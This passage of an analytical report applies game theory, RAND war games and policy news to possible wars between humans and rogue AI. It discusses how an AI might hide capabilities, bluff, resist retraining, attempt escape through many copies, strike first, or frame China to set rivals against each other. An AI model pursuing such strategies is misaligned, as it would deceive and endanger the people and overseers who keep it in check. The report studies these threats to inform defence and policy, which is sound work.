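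The two sides can be somewhat over-optimistic and still reach a deal. At this level of destruction, a deal is possible as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning total no more than 1.25. Here they total 1.4, so no deal is possible. If war would destroy 30 per cent of the resources, the same estimates would lead the two sides to demand shares of 0.63 and 0.35, which total 0.98, so a deal would be just possible.

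Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds in a war between humans and AI would be hard to judge. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. Biological and chemical weapons might do nothing to a computer. States that go to war have often fought each other before, but humans and AI would have no earlier war to learn from.

Uncertainty doesn't have to produce disagreement, because both sides could be equally unsure and arrive at the same odds. Goldstein replies that the two sides may analyse the same evidence very differently, and that humans are likely to be overconfident because many assume AI will always be docile. If humans were certain they would win, they would demand 80 per cent of the resources, and a deal would be possible only if the AI put its own chance of winning at 25 per cent or less.

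Either side could try to correct the other's mistake by demonstrating a capability, but doing so might make that capability useless. If an AI proved that it could shut down a power grid, engineers would look for the flaw it had used and repair it. If a government demonstrated a hidden off-switch, the AI would know what to disable. Both sides therefore have reason to hide what they can do, and a weak side has reason to bluff.

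Goldstein recommends war games that involve AI systems, better tests of the abilities that matter in a war, and more research into how models reach their decisions. These would improve human estimates but would be less useful if a model behaved differently when it suspected it was being tested. The AI's estimate also has to be accurate, because an AI that underrates human resistance could start a war that humans had correctly expected to win.

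### A rival that is growing stronger

Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, they may fight because those odds are about to change. Suppose humans and an AI must divide resources worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period settles the division for both. The human chance of winning is 0.9 now but will fall to 0.1 in the second period. War destroys 20 per cent of the resources.

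If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, the most they can get in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period, the AI could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting, so it will leave them no more than 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to humans, less than the 1.44 they expect from attacking, so they attack early.

The AI can expect only 0.16 from this war, so it would be willing to promise humans all of the first period's resources and half of the second's. This would give humans 1.5 and the AI 0.5, which both would prefer to war. But once the second period came, the AI could get 0.72 by fighting and would have no reason to settle for 0.5. Humans can see this in advance, so they have no reason to rely on the promise.

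Whether humans have reason to attack depends on the size and speed of the shift. If their chance of winning fell only to 0.4, peace could be worth up to 1.52 and they would have no reason to attack. To see the effect of speed, suppose there are three periods and a war in the first settles them all. If humans' chance of winning drops from 0.9 to 0.1 after the first period, war at the start is worth 2.16 and peace at most 1.56. But if the chance is 0.5 in the second period and reaches 0.1 only in the third, peace is worth up to 2.20, still more than war, because the AI is too weak in the second period to demand much.

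Governments have attacked rivals before to keep them from growing stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to prevent Russia from overtaking it. Goldstein expects AI to produce larger and faster shifts in power than these. AI systems improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, and AI that does AI research might speed up progress. An AI that expected humans to attack before it grew stronger might also strike first, or hide how fast it was improving.

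Some of the most obvious compromises between humans and an AI would shift power between them. Fearon describes this problem with strategically important territory, which makes whoever gets it stronger in the next dispute. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria. An off-switch would have the same effect. An AI that accepted a reliable one would have little chance in any later conflict, so it would have to trust humans not to use the switch as soon as they had it. Humans who allowed an AI to improve itself would likewise have to trust it not to use its new abilities against them.

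Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. The three-period example supports this, since slowing the shift in power was enough to make peace possible without changing anyone's aims. Both measures would require mutual restraint between states, which arms races make difficult.

### Keeping a war limited

Even if war broke out, both sides might want to limit it. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a table in which the first number in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row.

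| | The other side fights a total war | The other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This is another stag hunt. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

Enemies who can barely talk to each other have often managed to agree on limits in war. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, which are solutions that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. If several people are offered a prize for all picking the same positive number without talking, most of them pick 1. In war, a coastline or a border can be a focal point, and so can the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. China and the United States fought each other in Korea but not on their own territory. Both could tell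 where that limit was and would know at once if someone crossed it.

Many of these limits work because each side can respond in kind. In 1962, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara proposed aiming at the enemy's armed forces instead of its civilians, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. An AI might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return. Its copies might not be divided into soldiers and non-combatants either, since any copy of a general-purpose system could join the fighting. Its computers might also be in human cities, where humans could hardly attack them without killing their own people.

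Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry. Developers could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate. Humans could give AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war might be about a border. He also adapts a 1955 idea from the physicist Leo Szilard. Humans would publish a "price list" matching each human city to a particular computer cluster, so that an AI would know which cluster it would lose if it destroyed a given city.

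Threatening a computing cluster deters an AI only if the AI needs that cluster. An AI planning a war would presumably keep copies of itself elsewhere, much as a company might back up its files in several countries. Territory would be more valuable as a hostage if it contained factories and power stations that were hard to replace, but these would also make the AI stronger.

### What an AI could lose

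A threat of punishment deters only if the target expects to be better off by obeying. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that a misaligned AI would not expect this under present law. Its owner can legally delete or retrain it at any time and has good commercial reasons to do so, because a system that shares more of the owner's goals is worth more. The AI therefore already expects the worst punishment humans could threaten, even if it obeys. Economists make the same point about capital punishment. If someone already condemned to death commits another crime, a court has no harsher sentence to impose.

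The threat of shutdown could still deter an AI that expected to stay in use if it behaved. To use this threat, a government would have to leave some misaligned systems running, which few people would accept. Most owners would rather replace such a system as soon as they discovered it was misaligned.

Humans could also threaten something the AI needs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", an emergency system that would cripple the world's production of the most advanced AI chips if an AI tried to take over. They expect this to hurt the AI much more than people, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. In the bargaining model, the threat means that war would destroy a larger share of what the AI wants, so the AI demands less to keep the peace. An AI with an even chance of winning demands 40 per cent of the resources if war would destroy 20 per cent of them, but only 25 per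 cent if war would destroy half.

A dead hand might go off by accident, and a hostile state or criminal group could threaten to trigger it. It would also have little effect on an AI that already had enough chips for its purposes.

Deterrence by defence looks more promising because humans would only have to make the AI's attack likely to fail, without finding out what it values. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an unreliable off-switch would help. If an AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning and humans add a switch that works a quarter of the time, its chance falls to 37.5 per cent and the share it demands falls from 40 to 30 per cent.

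A defence deters an attacker only if the attacker loses something by failing. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of escaping from its developers' computers. If its position is secure and a failed attempt would end that, it should stay where it is. If it expects to be deleted next week anyway, it loses nothing by trying. A hundred independent attempts, perhaps by different copies, would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

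Unlike punishment, defences can stop an attack that they fail to deter. But they have to stop every attempt, including those by attackers that learn, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

### Power, unity and stable aims

Goldstein's argument assumes that neither side is much stronger than the other. The model also applies when the sides are very unequal, but the result is bad for humans. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, it would demand at least 98 per cent of them. There would still be a bargaining range, but humans would get at most 2 per cent, and would keep that only as long as the AI would lose something by fighting them.

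The model also treats the AI systems as one side. Unless they were all copies of a single system, they would need some way to make collective decisions. Goldstein imagines them pooling money in cryptocurrency, holding online votes and using cyberattacks to punish members that broke the rules. They could also fight without a government, as guerrillas do in a civil war.

Humans would find it easier to defeat AI systems that struggle to coordinate. Schelling observed that a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate, and Goldstein suggests developing AI systems that think in very different ways so that they would find it hard to cooperate. But such systems are also harder to make peace with, because a deal is of little use if the system that signs it can't stop the others from fighting. Measures that make AI weaker in war could therefore also leave humans with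 nobody to negotiate with.

Humans would hardly be united either. If one government offered an AI computing power in return for help against a rival, the AI would have less reason to settle with humanity as a whole. The model does not account for such separate deals, though they have been common in human wars.

Stable aims matter because a deal is a promise about later behaviour. A government's successors may break its treaties, but laws, officials and public opinion usually make this difficult. An AI's developers could retrain it next month, and the new version might have different aims. An AI that aimed to keep a bargain would then have to resist retraining, which is one of the things humans would most want to prevent. The agents of 2026 mostly seemed to be pursuing their immediate task, and an agent that aims only to pass its current test has little to gain from a long-term settlement.

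An AI that can plan around human defences should also be able to work out whether the gains from attacking outweigh the losses, so it may be possible to deter it or bargain with it. Some people reject this approach because they expect an AI catastrophe to resemble a natural disaster, which cannot be negotiated with, more than a war between rivals. That comparison fits an ordinary computer worm but not an agent.

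The objection is more persuasive about trust. An AI could respond to every threat and offer and still break its word as soon as doing so benefited it, as the AI in the two-period example would. And if an AI were so strong that nothing humans did could affect it, they would have no more leverage over it than they have over a hurricane.

### Mutual fear

Humanity and an AI might fight because each fears the other, as well as over resources. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that writers such as Bostrom and Omohundro have concentrated on an AI that carries out its objective in an unexpected way, and have neglected the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If each side could destroy the other, this could lead to all-out war. He concludes that trying to keep AI under control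 might bring about the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

The charge of neglect is a little unfair, because Omohundro expected AI systems to protect themselves. But Totschnig is right that self-protection is more dangerous if both sides do it, as in any security dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein model a similar conflict. If humans and an AI ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. A human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. A company that replaced a faulty model with a better one, as software companies routinely do, would therefore be attacking it. The company would get the benefit of the replacement, but everyone the AI expected to side with the company would share the danger from the AI.

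In this game, each side would attack even without fear, because attacking is its best choice even if it is certain that the other is harmless. If a lone attacker instead got only 2,500, the game would be a stag hunt, and each side should leave the other alone if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will do the same. Two sides that both prefer peace could then destroy each other out of suspicion.

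Totschnig's conclusion depends on whether the situation between humans and an AI is closer to a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, giving up some control might reassure the AI enough to prevent a war. In a prisoner's dilemma, the AI would attack even if reassured, and looser control would make its attack more likely to succeed. Humans would need to know a good deal about the AI's aims to tell which game they were in.

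### Property and contract rights

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein want to change the strategic situation by giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have. They think these rights would make people safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer or deserves moral concern.

In one game-theoretic model, a ban on deleting or retraining AI systems is too fragile to rely on. The ban would force humans to treat an AI better while they went on making it work for them. The AI would rebel unless its payoff from this arrangement was more than 1,000, and humans would do better to leave the AI alone unless theirs was more than 3,000. The total available to divide equals the payoff from a one-sided attack. If that total is 5,000, both conditions can be met, but if it is 3,999, they can't. The AI would also have reason to doubt the law,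 because humans would gain by repealing it.

They therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI that wanted computing power could earn it, perhaps by designing a vaccine, and could go to court if its customer refused to pay. A mutual promise not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it once it was broken. But courts can enforce small contracts, and each one makes both sides a little richer.

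In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so peace is possible but still depends on trust.

Trade can also reduce the danger of a power shift. In the two-period example, humans attacked early because war was worth 1.44 to them and peace at most 1.28. If trade made the second period's resources worth 16 per cent more, and humans received all of that gain, waiting would be worth as much to them as attacking. The AI would probably keep part of the gain once it was the stronger side, so the gain would have to be larger.

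Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence from human conflicts that trade makes peace more likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade between countries also find that it makes war less likely. But these people and countries had broadly similar needs and abilities. Trade also did not stop Britain and Germany, which were important trading partners, from going to war in 1914.

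#### How long trade would last

The figure of 1,667 exchanges holds only if both sides expect trade to continue. If the chance of trade ending were above 0.06 per cent in each round, the expected total would never reach 5,000. At one exchange a day, that is roughly a 20 per cent chance in any given year. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would only increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only while the discount is small. An AI that expected a better model to replace it within a year or two would have little reason to wait for later gains.

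Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, but this would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, since any computing power it used to control repair robots would be unavailable for the search.

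They acknowledge that the argument depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips gains by hiring people. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy would be better off doing the work itself, taking over the world's power supply and letting "humans starve in the dark".

#### Whether rights would make AI more dangerous

An AI with property could buy weapons, political influence or computing power. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights matter only for AI of intermediate power. Humans can control a weak system with or without rights, and a system that could defeat humanity without losses would have no reason to respect anyone's property, in which case, they write, "we are dead either way." For the systems in between, they think war is almost certain without rights, so granting them would at worst postpone it.

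However, postponing a war could make it much worse if the AI used the time to become unbeatable. The proposal would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems would have to disclose how they used their computing power, and would be barred from investing in weapons and from improving themselves without human oversight. The proposal also advises against giving AI a right to privacy or to make copies of itself. An AI with property could face graded punishments, from a small fine to a ban on certain kinds of business, because it would have something to lose besides its existence.

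For deterrence, this is the most useful part of the proposal, but it depends heavily on inspection. If an AI could hide its research or its investments, the rights would make it stronger and the duties would have little effect. The comparison with companies is also imperfect, because a company acts through people and a court can send its directors to prison.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late, because granting them to AI systems that humans could still exploit would mean giving up the benefits of exploiting them, which would show that humans were sincere. Some people worry that the decision would be irreversible, but Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would quickly unite to withdraw the rights after a serious attack. An AI would know this too, however, and if it thought that it could lose everything it owned because a different system attacked, it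 would have less reason to rely on its rights.

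## How governments would respond to an attack by an AI

A government can threaten or bargain with an AI only if it knows it is facing one. After a large cyberattack, officials might spend weeks unsure whether the attacker was a hostile state, a terrorist group or an AI system outside anyone's control. The break-ins of 2026 did too little damage to show how governments would act during such uncertainty, so most of the evidence comes from role-play.

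### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

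In the first turn, participants learnt that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants received confirmation that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

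Participants' preferred response depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had carried out the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They thought the United States could not do all of this at once, since it could hardly mobilise against Chinese forces near Taiwan while asking the Chinese government for close technical help.

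The table uses invented numbers to show why attribution, or establishing who or what carried out an attack, matters so much here. It lists how much the United States would lose with each response.

| | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 0 | 100 |
| Cooperate with China | 40 | 0 |
| Take emergency measures and keep investigating | 15 | 15 |

Confronting China if it is innocent does the most harm, because it risks a nuclear war and loses the partner that the United States needs. Cooperating with China if it is guilty gives the attacker time and information. Suppose the first mistake does 100 units of harm, the second does 40, and investigating does 15 whoever is responsible. If officials see a 60 per cent chance that China did it, the expected harm is 0.4 × 100 = 40 from confrontation, 0.6 × 40 = 24 from cooperation, and 15 from investigating. Investigating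 is the best choice as long as the chance is between 37.5 and 85 per cent.

But if officials expect more attacks, they expect waiting to do more harm. Once that harm reaches 30, waiting is never the best choice, and they have to choose between confrontation and cooperation on the evidence they have. Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. If that meant confronting the most likely suspect, it would be a mistake in this example for a government that was only 60 per cent sure, because cooperation would still do less harm on average. Confrontation becomes the better choice only above about 71 per cent.

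#### Measures that don't depend on the attacker

Participants also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Jackson similarly argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

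Participants expected even "no regret" emergency measures to do considerable economic and social harm, and asked for estimates that nobody could give them. They also doubted that the government could carry the measures out, because it didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, private companies ran most of them, and many robots came from abroad. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Some wanted manufacturers to build physical off-switches into the machines. In one exercise, participants pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system they needed to coordinate the measures.

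They disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought the threat might justify asking civilians to destroy machines that the AI could use. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

#### What participants wanted to know about the AI

Once participants knew that an AI was responsible, they had to guess its goals before choosing a response. They wanted to understand its motives and "psychology", partly to find a way to communicate with it. They also wanted to know where it came from, who owned it, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental.

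Some participants suggested capturing a copy of the AI and studying it. Investigators could then run the kind of experiment Kenton and colleagues describe to distinguish an agent's goals from the means it uses to reach them, provided the copy didn't realise it was being tested. Participants were unsure whether the government had the skills to do this quickly. Most people with those skills work for AI companies.

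#### How much the exercises show

There were only four runs, and current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places across them. Analysts at RAND and elsewhere filled the rest, and in one run 9 of the 12 participants were junior analysts. The researchers also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

The scenario is a bigger limitation. The researchers chose to emphasise a loss of control, and they confirmed the attribution in the second turn. Real officials might not get that confirmation after a week, and might not believe it if they did. Nobody played the Chinese government, so we can't tell from the exercises whether China would have offered to cooperate or accepted an American offer.

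The main finding doesn't depend much on these details. In any crisis, it is hard to confront a country while relying on its help, and a larger sample of officials would probably notice this too. The exercises are much weaker evidence about which option a real government would choose.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

In every run, participants wanted to strike back at the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, examined some of the drastic options the following month in a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considers an AI that has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He looks only at methods that could work worldwide and that the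 United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

The United States could detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse would put about 500 volts into an antenna one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small components connected to it.

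It is very uncertain whether an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear detonation would destroy the computers running the AI. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. The strongest part of the pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses in between for the atmosphere to recover.

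An electromagnetic pulse used against an AI might do more damage to power grids than to computers. That could deprive the AI of electricity, but people would also lose power and much of what they needed to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, it might gain an advantage. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked exactly like an American first strike and might respond in kind. Vermeer concludes that using a pulse this way may not be viable.

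#### Shutting down the internet

In a shutdown, governments would try to prevent an AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

One option for governments is to disrupt the system that networks use to exchange information about what routes data can take. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at the same time, but most of them are probably outside the country.

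Another option is to shut down the servers at the top of the internet's address book, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. This is politically easier, because nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers are American, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many networks keep their own copies of the addresses, so the effect would take about a day to spread. The AI might not need the address book, since it could use the numerical addresses directly.

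The last option is to disconnect cables and internet exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. An AI could still use satellites and private connections.

Any of these would do great harm, because payments, public safety, industrial control systems and much else depend on the internet. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

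#### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is a specialised AI tool, which could take two forms. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it.

The vermin and the hunter/killer would do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown, but both are speculative. The vermin would have to evolve faster than the rogue AI could remove them. An off-switch would let people get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first. A more basic problem with the hunter/killer is that it may need so much independence to beat an unconstrained opponent that people could lose control of it as well. Its one important advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while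 the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he considers none of them reliable. He recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries before one happens. He is pessimistic partly because of the cases he chose. He left out simpler local measures, such as cutting the power to infected data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. Local measures might be enough if engineers noticed the AI while it was still in a few buildings.

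Even the more promising options would involve other countries. If a hunter/killer AI followed its target onto Chinese computers, it would be breaking into them, and China might reasonably treat this as an American attack. So the United States might need China's consent even for methods it could technically use alone.

### Whether a common enemy would unite rivals

Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. People sometimes hope that a hostile AI would similarly unite the United States and China. Participants in RAND's exercises partly shared this hope, since in every run they thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI.

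They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. This is a sensible precaution, but it works against the cooperation they wanted. States with a common enemy can still mistake each other's defensive moves for threats (the security dilemma), and the common enemy may make them more nervous. If the United States sent ships towards Taiwan to discourage an invasion while its officials were claiming that an AI had paralysed the country, China might think it was preparing to attack.

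Rival governments might cooperate against an attacking AI, as they have sometimes done against a common human enemy. The United States and Britain fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, though they had distrusted it for decades. But the Americans hid their atomic bomb project from the Soviets, Soviet spies stole its secrets anyway, and the alliance broke down within a few years of victory. In China, the Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war in 1937 to resist Japan, but their troops were fighting each other again by 1941.

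In both cases, the partners could see the enemy's armies and had little doubt who had sent them. A rogue AI would be harder to unite against. One government might think the other had invented the threat or was secretly directing it. The damage could also be uneven. If the AI disabled American ports and left Chinese ones working, China might hope to gain from the crisis and be slow to help. And because disconnecting networks is expensive, each side would prefer the other to do more of it.

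Rival governments are therefore most likely to unite if the AI seriously threatens both, neither can stop it alone, and both believe it is acting on its own behalf. Meeting the last condition would require them to share evidence.

### Proving that an AI acted alone

Investigators might identify the model behind an attack and still not know whether anyone was directing it, or who. Anyone can download some Chinese and American models, so a criminal outside China might be using a Chinese model. To show that an AI acted alone, investigators would have to show that nobody ordered the attack, which is hard to prove.

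The best evidence would be the developer's own records, such as the model's instructions and reasoning. Even with access to such records, METR's investigators needed an OpenAI model to help them read what OpenAI's agents had written in July 2026. The Chinese government would have much less reason to trust a summary from an American company, and an American government would have the same doubts about a summary from a Chinese company.

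The AI might also tamper with the evidence. If the United States and China would cooperate against a rogue AI but fight each other over a Chinese attack, the AI has a strong reason to make its attack look Chinese. It could route the attack through Chinese servers or copy the methods of Chinese military hackers. Investigators have seen human attackers use these tricks, but an AI trying to survive would benefit more than most attackers from setting the two countries against each other.

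Governments could make an attack by an AI easier to investigate by agreeing beforehand on what would count as evidence. Developers might keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and deposit digital fingerprints of their models so that investigators could recognise an escaped copy. A laboratory in a country both sides trust could examine the evidence. But the records that show what an AI did may also reveal how to build it, just as arms control inspections can expose military secrets.

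#### Why a state might blame an AI

A state would also have a motive to lie about an attack, because governments would respond differently to China than to a rogue AI. Suppose China carried out the attack and then announced that one of its models had escaped. If American officials believed this, they would ask for China's help and set aside their plans to retaliate. The lie might even give China access to the investigation.

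States have disguised their attacks before. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread around the world disguised as criminal ransomware. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. NotPetya also infected the Russian oil company Rosneft, so a state's own losses are weak evidence of its innocence. If an attack hit both America and China, officials shouldn't rule out either government as the attacker.

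A government's claim that an AI escaped is weak evidence of its innocence, because a guilty government would say the same thing. The victim can learn more by asking for cooperation that a guilty government would find risky. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that China ordered an attack, and they ask it to hand over the developer's records and let foreign experts inspect the data centre. If 90 per cent of innocent governments would agree but only 20 per cent of guilty ones would, China's agreement lowers the chance that it is guilty to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18 per cent.

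In practice, the difference might be smaller, because an innocent government might refuse in order to protect its secrets, and a guilty one might use AI to produce convincing forgeries.

States could also agree to hold each other responsible for harm done by AI systems that escape from their territory. An attacker would then gain less by falsely claiming that its system had escaped, since it would be held responsible either way. But an honest government would also be less willing to admit an escape, and an early warning might be the best chance of stopping the system. A lower penalty for states that report an escape promptly would help, though a state that attacked could also get the lower penalty by quickly making a false report.

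A government whose own AI had caused a disaster might also falsely blame a foreign enemy, because voters would otherwise ask why it had allowed anyone to build the system.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

RAND's participants wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI that would already be in use when a crisis came. The two governments have since begun to set up an official channel, agreeing to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials thought the talks could also give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China could presumably use them in the same way. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans wanted to talk because they feared China was winning the race.

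After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could be as important as the AI channel, because in a crisis like the one RAND describes, the two militaries would be watching each other while civilian officials discussed the AI.

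The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", meaning superintelligence, while the Chinese government announced one for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference in names probably reflects only Trump's preferred vocabulary. But when Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence at their next summit, in Shenzhen in November, they didn't go into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

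Before that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Two days before the Shenzhen summit's main meeting, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. The threshold for sending an alert is hard to set. A low threshold would require each side to tell its rival about many embarrassing failures and reveal what its models can do, while with a high one, the first warning may come after an AI has already spread. It isn't obvious whether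 either government would have reported something like the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody.

A channel also helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI that had compromised telephone networks might imitate an official's voice, so both sides would need a way to confirm who was speaking.

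Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This might make it a little harder for a state to blame its own military AI for an attack, because the state would be admitting that it had broken the agreement. It could still blame a company's model. The agreement also wouldn't restrain an escaped AI, since no government would be giving it orders.

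Bessent presented the agreement as separate from the competition for AI supremacy. That same week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. He also said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Officials who already hold that view would probably suspect China first if a scenario like RAND's occurred. This is a good reason to practise using the channel on small incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

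## The objection that a capable tool can still be a weapon

Bessent's warning about Chinese models in cyberattacks was about AI that does what its users want. Critics of the adversary framing can argue that governments should concentrate on this danger. Criminals already find AI useful, and a reliable method of controlling it would give enormous power to whoever had that method. A weapon can also be worth using even if it is unreliable. Some scholars add that AI is too general a technology to be called either a weapon or an adversary, since it is more like electricity.

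### Attacks by people who use AI

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or bought access to commercial models from illicit resellers. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

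These attacks suggest that misuse was the more common danger in late 2026. AI systems had also broken into companies without orders, but only in a small number of security tests. This doesn't refute the forecast that AI will become an adversary, because that forecast is mainly about more capable systems. But a government preparing only for a rogue AI would be neglecting the attacks already under way.

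The British agency thought the attackers were doing familiar things faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. But a large enough fall in cost can make new things possible. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, calls one possibility "scientific strip-mining". It estimates that a team of half a dozen mathematicians might cost $1 million for each long-shot idea about how to break a code, while AI agents could produce and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars.

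At $300 per thousand, $1 million would pay for more than three million of the AI's ideas. They would be the better buy even if each had only a millionth of the human idea's chance of success. That advantage holds only if checking each idea is cheap. A computer can quickly check whether a code-breaking method works, but finding out whether a new pathogen is deadly takes a laboratory.

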